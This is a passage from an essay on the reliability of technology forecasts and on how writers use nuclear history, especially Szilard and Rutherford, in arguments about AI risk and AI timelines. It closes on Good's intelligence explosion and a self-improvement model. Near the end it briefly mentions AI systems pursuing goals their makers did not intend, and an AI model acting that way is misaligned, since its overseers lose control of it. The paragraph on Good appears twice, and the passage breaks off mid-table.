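The model leaves out a great deal. In the model, the forecaster knows which parts are missing, but Wells did not know that he needed fission. Every part also arrives eventually, but the element Szilard wanted might not have existed. If each part has to wait for the one before, the total is 50 years instead of 23. The waits are often not independent, since a war or a large budget shortens them all and a cancelled programme stops work on every part. The model also ignores the way engineering work accumulates, so that ten years spent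 on a part usually bring it closer. And designers find ways round parts they can't get, as they did when the transistor meant that Clarke's relay stations no longer needed crews.

### Dismissals also contain dates

On 9 October 1903 the New York Times suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build a flying machine. The Wrights flew theirs ten weeks later. Rutherford's guess that scientists were "not likely ever" to make atomic energy pay is also a claim about timing, and it covers all future dates. People who dismiss a technology rarely have to defend the date they imply, though they know no more than its supporters about undiscovered facts and future budgets.

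Supporters can also be too cautious. Clarke (1945) told readers of *Wireless World* in February that year that relay satellites were "perhaps half a century ahead" and would be no use to post-war planners. In his October article for the magazine (1945), he reported that the Germans thought a similar project possible within fifty to a hundred years. *Geostationary Satellite Communications* dates the launch of the first commercial satellite of the kind, Early Bird, to 6 April 1965. Clarke's February estimate was therefore about thirty years too late, though in the same year he was far too optimistic about atomic rockets.

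Forecasts about AI have also missed in both directions. Simon's dates were decades too early. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that he and nearly everyone else, except the heads of AI companies, had expected too little. One forecast soon looked too low. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and it rose to 3.1 hours on 8 May.

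### Dates for advanced AI in late 2026

That survey came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of its users. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own research within about two years. The three sources' dates for advanced AI span more than twenty years.

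| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Median 2047 |
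| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |

Each group means something different by advanced AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, defines a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

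Metaculus has one question about when a weakly general AI system will be devised and another about a general system. The weakly general system must pass a typed Turing test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learn a video game from 1984. Manifold's copy of the other question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the requirements for the general system. That system must hold a two-hour conversation, using pictures and sound as well as text, with judges who are trying to catch it out. It must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a model car.

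The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, or strictly that most of the panel will agree it has, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The same experts gave a 25% chance of its arriving by 2039 on that assumption. Without the assumption, the chance by 2039 is about

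0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

and the date by which AGI is more likely than not moves from 2050 to somewhere in the late 2050s.

The definitions don't explain the disagreement, though. Beating the best experts at virtually everything is harder than beating nine professionals in ten, yet the AI Futures Project expects the harder feat about twenty years earlier. Metaculus also gives a much earlier date than the Institute, even though its definition requires a robot's skills and the Institute's does not. The Institute's requirements on price and commercial sale might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Its survey was about six months older than the other forecasts, and some of the panel may have changed their minds since.

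*Will AGI Come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?* (Isshiki, 2026), a Japanese trade article, reports that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put nearly autonomous coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his own date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier.

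The main reason for the jump in November was an estimate by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the rate of progress by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

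If they are right, AI is shortening the wait for every remaining part at once, which the five-part model leaves out. Several of their simpler methods put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028 even without assuming any further speed-up. But these methods rely on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic and some of it self-reported, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR also said that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI's contribution would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and most of the reason for the November change would disappear.

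Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry, as they acknowledged, because they want AI companies to pause or slow down before building a Superhuman AI Researcher. Their date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without such a system, that won't show whether the forecast was right.

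## What it proves to cite forecasters who were right

Nobody can check a forecast like the AI Futures Project's until its date arrives, so people who want a warning taken seriously often cite an earlier forecaster who was right, usually Szilard. His case could support the claim that careful reasoning can sometimes reveal a technology or its dangers years before anyone can build it. It could also support the very different claim that such warnings are usually right, or right often enough to act on.

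One good case is enough to establish that people can foresee a technology or danger by reasoning, just as one flight refuted everyone who said that people would never fly. But the forecaster must have been right by more than luck. If a thousand people guess, a few will be right by chance, and Wells's choice of 1933 for his chemist's discovery was probably just a lucky guess. Szilard's case is a good one because his papers show much of the right reasoning. His success is almost no evidence for or against the other claim, which is about a proportion, because nobody can work out a proportion from the successes alone.

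### What memory does to the record

Suppose people have made 1,000 carefully argued warnings, and 5% of them were true. A true warning makes a good story, so suppose also that people remember 80% of the true ones and only 2% of the false ones:

true and remembered: 50 × 0.80 = 40

false and remembered: 950 × 0.02 = 19

share of remembered warnings that were true: 40 / (40 + 19) ≈ 68%

Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that such warnings are right 68% of the time, when they are right 5% of the time. This distortion is called selection bias. Anyone judging a new warning needs the base rate, which is the share of all comparable forecasts that came true, here 5%. The 68% does not apply to a new warning because it leaves out forecasts that were forgotten, and the new one may still be forgotten too.

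The sum is a case of Bayes's rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the base rate, a the share of true warnings that people remember, and b the share of false ones, then

share of remembered warnings that were true = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| Base rate (p) | True ones remembered (a) | False ones remembered (b) | Share of remembered warnings that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
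| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| 20% | 80% | 2% | 91% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 80% | 0.1% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so forgetting equal shares of both kinds of forecast doesn't change the result. The last row describes a collection of failed forecasts, such as the online catalogue of incorrect AI predictions.

The famous cases can't be used to work out how often warnings come true, because nobody has measured how much more likely true warnings are to be remembered than false ones. If 68% of the famous warnings were true, the base rate would be 17% if true warnings were ten times as likely to be remembered, and 2% if they were a hundred times as likely. The problem is worse when a writer picks examples to support a case. Even with a base rate of 1%, there would be eight true and famous stories to choose from, enough for a chapter.

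### The dismissals people quote

Rutherford's "moonshine" is famous for the same reason. If eminent experts had dismissed all 1,000 of those warnings, they would have been right 950 times. But people enjoy quoting blunders. If they remembered 80% of the 50 wrong dismissals and 2% of the 950 right ones, 68% of the famous dismissals would be wrong.

People forget correct dismissals because nothing happens afterwards. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, which are supposed to run forever without fuel. No such machine has ever worked, and the Academy's decision rarely appears in lists of what experts said about new inventions.

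The figure of 95% is invented, and it may overstate how often experts are right. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and technical expertise made little difference. Predicting no change differs somewhat from dismissing a particular invention, but the result gives sceptics no reason to think they are usually right.

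### Counting the misses as well

To avoid selection bias, a researcher can choose forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they came true, and then score all of them. Hausfather and colleagues did this for climate projections. For technology in general, the success rates found by studies of this kind vary from 3% to 76%, mostly because the studies scored different things in different ways.

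In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges used a scale from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule was strict, since a forecast failed if seven judges gave it 2 and the eighth gave it 3, meaning "not yet". Satellite broadcasts to homes did very well, and human hibernation did very badly.

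Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they thought everything on the main list was more than 83% likely, so they were hugely overconfident.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted forecasters who had not become famous by being right. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from their nonfiction. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that Arb searched about a third of that nonfiction and marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. For predictions at least 30 years ahead, the results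 were:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Together they were right 44% of the time, or 37% if the ambiguous predictions and near misses count as wrong. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in that writer's average. Clarke's row is a good example of how selection bias can affect one person's reputation. People remember him for the relay satellites, but he was wrong slightly more often than he was right.

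Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been. Asimov got 48% of his difficult predictions right and Clarke got 58%, both higher than their overall rates. Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong. Asimov and Clarke may have had real insight into hard questions, but the top difficulty rating was for "prescient" predictions, and a scorer who knows that a prediction failed may be reluctant to call it prescient.

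### Why the scores differ

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score. It assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists each marked the forecasts they felt competent to judge on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast earned full marks if the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. The average mark was 0.76. Under a looser standard, which required only that a forecast point to a field where research had advanced and was still going on, 89% succeeded. That standard is too loose to be of much use, since Bhabha's forecast of fusion power would meet it.

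Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap could come from how the two studies treat dates. Fye's team allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. In February 1945, for example, Clarke forecast relay satellites for about 1995. Fye's rule allows an error of 15 years on a fifty-year forecast, so the satellites had to arrive between 1980 and 2010. They arrived in 1964, so the forecast fails. It succeeds under Kott and Perconti's rule because the satellites existed by 1995.

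Accuracy also varied by subject. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar split, with about 80% success for computers and communication and less than 50% for everything else. He thought this was because computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years by 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend. Kott and Perconti's sources also wrote at a time when, on their account, a major weapon commonly took two decades to develop. Some of the weapons they predicted for 2020 must already have been in design, which made their task easier than Szilard's.

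The lowest scores come from the software engineer Dan Luu, who started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and marked their predictions strictly as written. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of the three he could score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil has claimed 86%, and Luu based the 7% on a list that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited to support that claim. Luu explains such reputations by noting that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and almost nobody checks the other 480.

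Luu and Karnofsky disagree even when they use the same data. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky noted that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, but still considered Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three came out as true. His method is harsh, because a single dissenting rater can pull an average away from "true", but a dissenter can also pull an average away from "false", and 32 predictions still came out as false.

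Luu also criticises Arb's scoring, with good reason. One passage that Arb marked as unambiguously right is a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, and questions can't be right or wrong. Luu still thinks the three science fiction writers did considerably better than the futurists on his list.

Luu and Karnofsky disagree because they define success differently. Luu wants to know whether anyone should rely on a prediction as written. Karnofsky wants to know whether thoughtful people can see anything at all of the distant future, and treats overconfidence as a separate fault. Szilard would do well by Karnofsky's standard but badly by Luu's, because his patent named beryllium and heavy neutrons. Karnofsky's standard is enough for deciding whether to look into a warning, but choosing a precaution requires something close to Luu's, since a precaution against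 the wrong mechanism may not work.

Forecasters can also score well by being cautious. When Luu wrote, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bet against other people's rash claims, and nobody could have learned from such bets that a chain reaction was possible.

### The sample nobody has

None of these studies gives a base rate for warnings of danger. They mostly score predictions that a device would exist. Wise found that predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and a warning of danger is a prediction about effects. The studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted, although Kott and Perconti consider failing to predict a technology as serious as making a wrong prediction.

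*Examples of early action on risks* (AI Impacts, 2016) offers a list closer to what is needed. It looks for past efforts with six features, which match the criteria of Korzekwa's later survey apart from severity. An effort had to begin at least fifteen years before the expected event. Some people had argued that very few efforts of this kind succeed, which would be bad news for work on AI safety. AI Impacts wanted to know whether such efforts tend to fail or hardly anyone makes them.

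The four entries on the list are Szilard's patent, his campaign for secrecy, the letter to Roosevelt and Wells's novel. All four concern nuclear weapons, so they count as only one case when estimating how often warnings are right. AI Impacts gives no success rate and could not have calculated one from this list.

The famous cases cannot show how often warnings are true. If people were 40 times as likely to remember a true warning as a false one, then 55% of remembered warnings would be true when 3% of all warnings were true, and 99% when 76% were. Either way, a reader would find more famous successes than failures.

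### Judging the argument instead

Someone with a new warning can fairly reply that its truth does not depend on how other people's warnings turned out, and that critics should read the argument. Bayes's rule shows how much reading it can achieve. Start with a base rate of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a careful reader finds no flaw in 90% of true warnings, and none in 30% of false ones either. Then finding no flaw triples the odds:

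1/19 × (90/30) = 3/19, or about 14%

Now suppose there is an experiment that gives a positive result for 90% of true warnings and only one false warning in a thousand:

1/19 × (90/0.1) = 900/19, or about 98%

A good enough test makes the base rate almost irrelevant. The neutron counts of March 1939 were such a test for the chain reaction, but Szilard's readers in 1934 had only his argument.

The reply is weakest when the reader is a poor judge of flaws, and most readers do not know how often a false warning would have convinced them. The Academy in Paris had this problem with perpetual motion machines in 1775. It could not cite the conservation of energy, which rules out all such machines, because physicists did not establish that law until the 1840s. The long record of failures was a reasonable substitute for finding the flaw in each new design.

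Expert readers ought to do better, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Luu found that the accurate forecasters he studied knew their subjects deeply. But he picked them from memory because he already thought their records were good, a bias he acknowledges. In Wise's sample, which was not chosen that way, experts did little better than anyone else.

### Comparable to what?

Another reply is that a base rate depends on which forecasts count as comparable. In 1934 a critic could have classed Szilard with physicists extending known physics, with inventors who patented ideas without having a material that worked, or with people predicting the end of civilisation. These groups, known as reference classes, have different success rates, and no rule determines which one is right.

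This is a good answer to anyone who quotes a single base rate as if it settled the matter. It does not make base rates useless, and it cuts against the people citing Szilard as well, since they have also chosen a class. A broad class has many cases but few that resemble the new one. A narrow class has cases that resemble it closely but very few of them. AI Impacts' six features leave one danger, which turned out to be real. A single success would be unsurprising at almost any base rate: even if only 10% of such warnings were true, there would be a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. (For predictions of human extinction, Tegmark and Bostrom's caution about survivors applies as well.)

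A sensible procedure is to choose several plausible classes before counting, then check whether the decision depends on which one is used. Suppose they give rates between 2% and 30%. The choice of class matters for a precaution that is worth taking only if the rate is at least 20%, but not for one that is worth taking even at 2%, as keeping a patent secret probably was.

Forecasts about AI show how much the choice of comparison matters. A forecast of rapid progress looks far too bold when grouped with Herbert Simon's predictions of the 1950s and 1960s, but recent forecasts point the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a September 2025 paper found both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many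 subjects), and QuaLITY (understanding of long passages).

That is a reason to distrust low expert forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but other forecasters have not made the same mistake. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were basically right on tests of AI research and hard mathematics, fairly close on using a computer and repairing software, and 20 percentage points too low on hacking exercises. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. These forecasters already expected fast progress, with a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The underestimates may therefore depend partly on which forecasters the Institute asked, and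 when.

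## How arguments about AI risk use these cases

Writers who warn about AI seldom argue that past warnings have usually come true. Most of them tell Szilard's story, or some part of it, and draw a lesson. The main lessons are these:

- An expert's dismissal of a technology is weak evidence against it.
- People can know in advance that a drastic change is coming.
- A ten per cent chance of catastrophe is not remote.
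- People should act before they have proof.

The historical record gives each of them some support, though often less than the retellings suggest.

### Experts who said no

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his reply on the website Edge to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who also replied, had suggested a gap of centuries. Russell answered that the time between an authority calling something impossible and somebody seeing how to do it may be only hours. Five years later, in *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than a day. He concluded that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy".

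Nobody solved the problem that day. Szilard had not yet identified the element his argument depended on, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. That is still far less than centuries, so Russell's answer to Brooks is still correct, but *Human Compatible* makes the discovery look much easier than it was.

Rutherford dismissed atomic power because proton beams used far more energy than they released. Russell does not give this reason in either text. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, guesses instead that talk of atomic power may have made a physicist feel unappreciated, because splitting atoms was laborious. He also describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from "atomic fission", which was not discovered until five years later.

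An essay on the news site UnHerd includes the energy argument but presents Soddy and Rutherford as two experts who flatly disagreed, leaving a layperson of the early 1930s to choose between them. It advises that layperson to be uncertain, and therefore a little scared. But a careful reader could have believed both men, because Soddy had said that atoms held the energy and that he had no idea how to get it out, while Rutherford's figures showed that one way of getting it out would use more energy than it released.

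Rutherford gave a sound argument against one method and extended it too far. His story would be a reason to discount eminent sceptics in general only if he had merely been proud or stubborn. Anyone who uses his example against a sceptic about AI has to find out which methods the sceptic has in mind. Yudkowsky does this elsewhere in the same essay. Researchers often say AI must be far off because their own work is so hard, and he replies that their tools keep changing. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the start of that period, and the most common answer was five. This is a good argument, and Rutherford's actual reasoning illustrates it better than the essay's portrayal of him does.

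Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, which is more directly relevant to the question than anything from 1933 because it covers AI experts. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. It asked others a nearly identical question about every occupation, and their forecast gave the same chance within 121 years. A reader of the essay pointed out that the second group had first given dates for a series of particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked deserves little weight, whether it is reassuring or alarming.

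Some dismissals are weaker than Rutherford's because they come with no argument. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* criticizes a report for denying, without argument, that superhuman AI was possible, and this criticism does not depend on the Szilard example.

### Knowing that a change is coming

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a person can sometimes realise that a technology is possible and "thus know (before everyone else)" that the world is set for a drastic change.

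Szilard did not know this in 1933, because he did not know whether the element he needed existed. When he learned it in March 1939, researchers at several other laboratories knew it too.

Arrhenius is a better example. Carbon dioxide and coal fires both existed in 1896, so he could infer that burning coal would warm the climate without waiting for a discovery. His case is less useful to people warning about AI, because he expected the warming to improve the climate.

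Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues, more carefully, that people can sometimes predict what will follow from a development but can rarely predict when it will come, beyond a year or two ahead. His examples are Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939, and he correctly places Fermi's doubts after the discovery of fission. He adds that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but admits that he has lost the citation. The wider record of missed dates supports his claim about timing.

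### Ten per cent

The 2025 supplement is less careful. It conflates Fermi's "Nuts!" of 1939 with the 1933 idea of a chain reaction, and says that Fermi wanted to publish where Germany's "new chancellor", Hitler, could read it, though Hitler had by then been chancellor for six years.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument could have led Fermi to ten per cent, and suggest that the idea just felt crazy to him. But Fermi was guessing the result of a measurement that nobody had yet made, and a physicist could reach a low figure without feeling that world-changing events don't happen.

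They also say that Fermi's defenders invent reasons for him, for example that the Earth would already have exploded if chain reactions were possible. There is no sign that Fermi argued this way, but Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, did so in the same weeks. This supports their broader point that clever people can find plausible arguments against something true. The point doesn't favor people giving warnings, though, because clever people can also argue plausibly for something false.

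Rabi's reply to Fermi does not depend on the date. An honest estimate of a ten per cent chance of disaster is plainly worth acting on. It is harder to say how much lower the chance must be before people may ignore it, and the writers disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a sufficiently remote possibility is not worth thinking about. Russell, in his 2014 reply, asks only for a convincing argument that the possibility is "more-than-infinitesimal".

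Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, defend a very low threshold. Huw Price is a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly is a historian who directed it when they wrote. They were answering an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. They leave Szilard out and use the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals would fail in the cold. Their rule is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. As a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, they suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation:

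3 accidents a year / (100,000 flights a day × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

which they round to one in ten million.

This standard is very demanding. In the illustration by Ord and his colleagues, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument alone left a risk of one in a million, ten times what the standard allows. Hardly any argument about a new technology could establish a lower risk.

The rule also leaves out whether the precaution works. A precaution is worth taking if

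chance of disaster × chance the precaution prevents it × harm > cost

Suppose a precaution costs a thousandth as much as the disaster would. If it is certain to work, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. If it has only a one-in-fifty chance of working, the chance of disaster has to be above 5%. At Rabi's ten per cent, the precaution is worth taking in both cases, and at one in a million it is worth taking in neither.

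Price and Connelly also advise decision makers to listen to their experts. In 1934 that would have meant listening to Rutherford, who had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. They could reply that the advice concerns experts who are giving warnings, because wrongly ignoring a warning may do far more harm than wrongly heeding one. That is fair, but then the advice rests mostly on the size of the possible harm and much less on expertise.

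Price (2024), in *Calling Attention to Elephants*, addresses selection bias more directly than the other writers. He grants that far more fringe proposals in the history of science came to nothing than later won acceptance. Science normally sorts them out in time, he says, but with an extreme risk there may not be time, so somebody should look at many unlikely dangers early and expect most of them to be negligible. He applies the same reasoning to unlikely benefits such as cold fusion, the claim that nuclei can fuse in a laboratory cell near room temperature. Google paid several laboratories to re-examine it, and the scientific results were mainly negative. The rarity of fringe proposals that succeed is an objection to expensive precautions, but not to inexpensive re-examinations like this one.

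### Acting before there is proof

All these writers want people to act on AI before anyone can prove that it is dangerous. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues that waiting for a clear sign will fail. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, and students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish, and thinks a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no such signal for human-level AI, because people will always be able to argue about what each advance means.

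The nuclear case fits this quite well. The French paper of April 1939 worked a little like an alarm, since officials in Germany and Britain acted within days. But it did not settle whether a bomb was practical. Physicists went on disagreeing about that, and most people saw no unmistakable sign until Hiroshima.

The same history is good evidence that people can act before they have proof, but poor evidence that acting early makes them safer. When the British and American governments acted before they had proof, they built the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares end their account by saying that people have avoided some awful things because somebody forced the conversation, as Szilard did with Fermi. But that conversation did not prevent nuclear weapons. Fermi agreed to keep quiet, the French published anyway, and Germany failed to build a bomb mostly for internal reasons.

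### Nuclear history as a guide to policy

Other writers focus less on Szilard's foresight than on what governments did with the bomb. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give him and Rutherford two sentences, again without Rutherford's reason, and then say that AI today is "at a similar stage". It is unclear which stage they mean, because their paragraph runs from 1933 to Oppenheimer's later misgivings and the next compares current spending to the Manhattan Project. In 1933 the chain reaction was only an idea, but by 1943 thousands of people were building factories for the bomb.

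Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because comparisons with electricity or the printing press do not emphasise the danger to national security. This comes close to choosing a comparison for the conclusion it supports. Their main proposal adapts nuclear deterrence. A state that tried to seize sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or even striking its data centres. This works only if states know what their rivals are building. The Allies learned almost nothing about the German nuclear programme until late in the war, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right to ask for espionage and for data centres that outsiders can observe.

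A good deal of academic work now uses nuclear history in this way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. Hatz searched research databases and the web, excluded works that made no recommendations, and sorted the 43 into four problem areas.

| Problem area | History used | A lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
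| Early development and control | Fission to the first plans for international control | Don't leave safety work until just before powerful AI, because ideas leak even under heavy security |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Spending on safety can raise the risk, if it encourages rivals to deploy sooner |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms treaties | Keep track of chips, since software is much harder to inspect |
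| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show that risks stay below a set limit |

Hatz records many objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. Chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which nobody can do with uranium. Historians also have only one nuclear age to study and can't test how other policies would have turned out.

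She answers that a comparison can be useful even when the cases aren't closely similar. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say exactly how two rivalries differ. Its failures also serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it would have locked in the American lead. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead will probably look just as unfair to the others. Governments also once seriously discussed handing their most powerful weapon to an international body, so people can propose something equally ambitious for AI without seeming naive.

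This argument is persuasive within limits. Even if an agency modelled on the IAEA would be a bad idea for AI, working out why would still be informative. But Hatz mostly shows that researchers use the comparison in these ways. She does not test whether it leads them to better policies than they would have reached without it, and a search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will tend to miss people who looked for lessons and found none.

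Her claim also does not cover whether advanced AI is dangerous. If AI turned out to be harmless, the Baruch Plan would still be a useful warning about one-sided treaties, and deterrence theory would still describe how two frightened governments behave. Several of the works she reviews point out that the bombing of Hiroshima produced a shared sense of danger and nothing comparable exists for AI. Research on how to control a danger generally has to assume the danger exists, so 43 such works are not evidence that it does.

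## Whether reasoning about AI risk resembles Szilard's

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb usually mean either that AI research could feed on itself through recursive self-improvement or that capable systems could pursue goals their makers did not intend. The first claim has the same form as Szilard's argument, including a number that has to exceed 1, and researchers have begun to estimate that number. The second has much less in common with a chain reaction, but more observations support it in 2026 than supported Szilard's idea in 1933.

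### Good's machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the feedback in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at any intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so the machine could design one better than itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

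I. J. Good argued in 1965 that if a machine could surpass humans at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Like Szilard's idea of 1933, this argument is conditional. Good's machine did not exist, and Szilard had not yet found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. But "unquestionably" goes too far, because a machine might design a better one and the next improvement might then be much harder. Szilard was more careful about his condition, which was that the element had to emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed and be assembled in a large enough mass.

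A simple model shows what Good left out. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed set of computers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so doubling A doubles the research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, where λ is the return to research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. Progress also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so each doubling of A divides the speed by 2^β. Putting the two together,

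proportional growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. With λ = 0.5, doubling A speeds up research 1.41 times. If β = 0.4, rising difficulty divides that by 1.32. The net effect is a speed-up of 1.07 times, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If β = 0.6, rising difficulty divides it by 1.52, and each doubling takes about 7% more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

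| λ | β | Eleventh doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 months | 7½ years |
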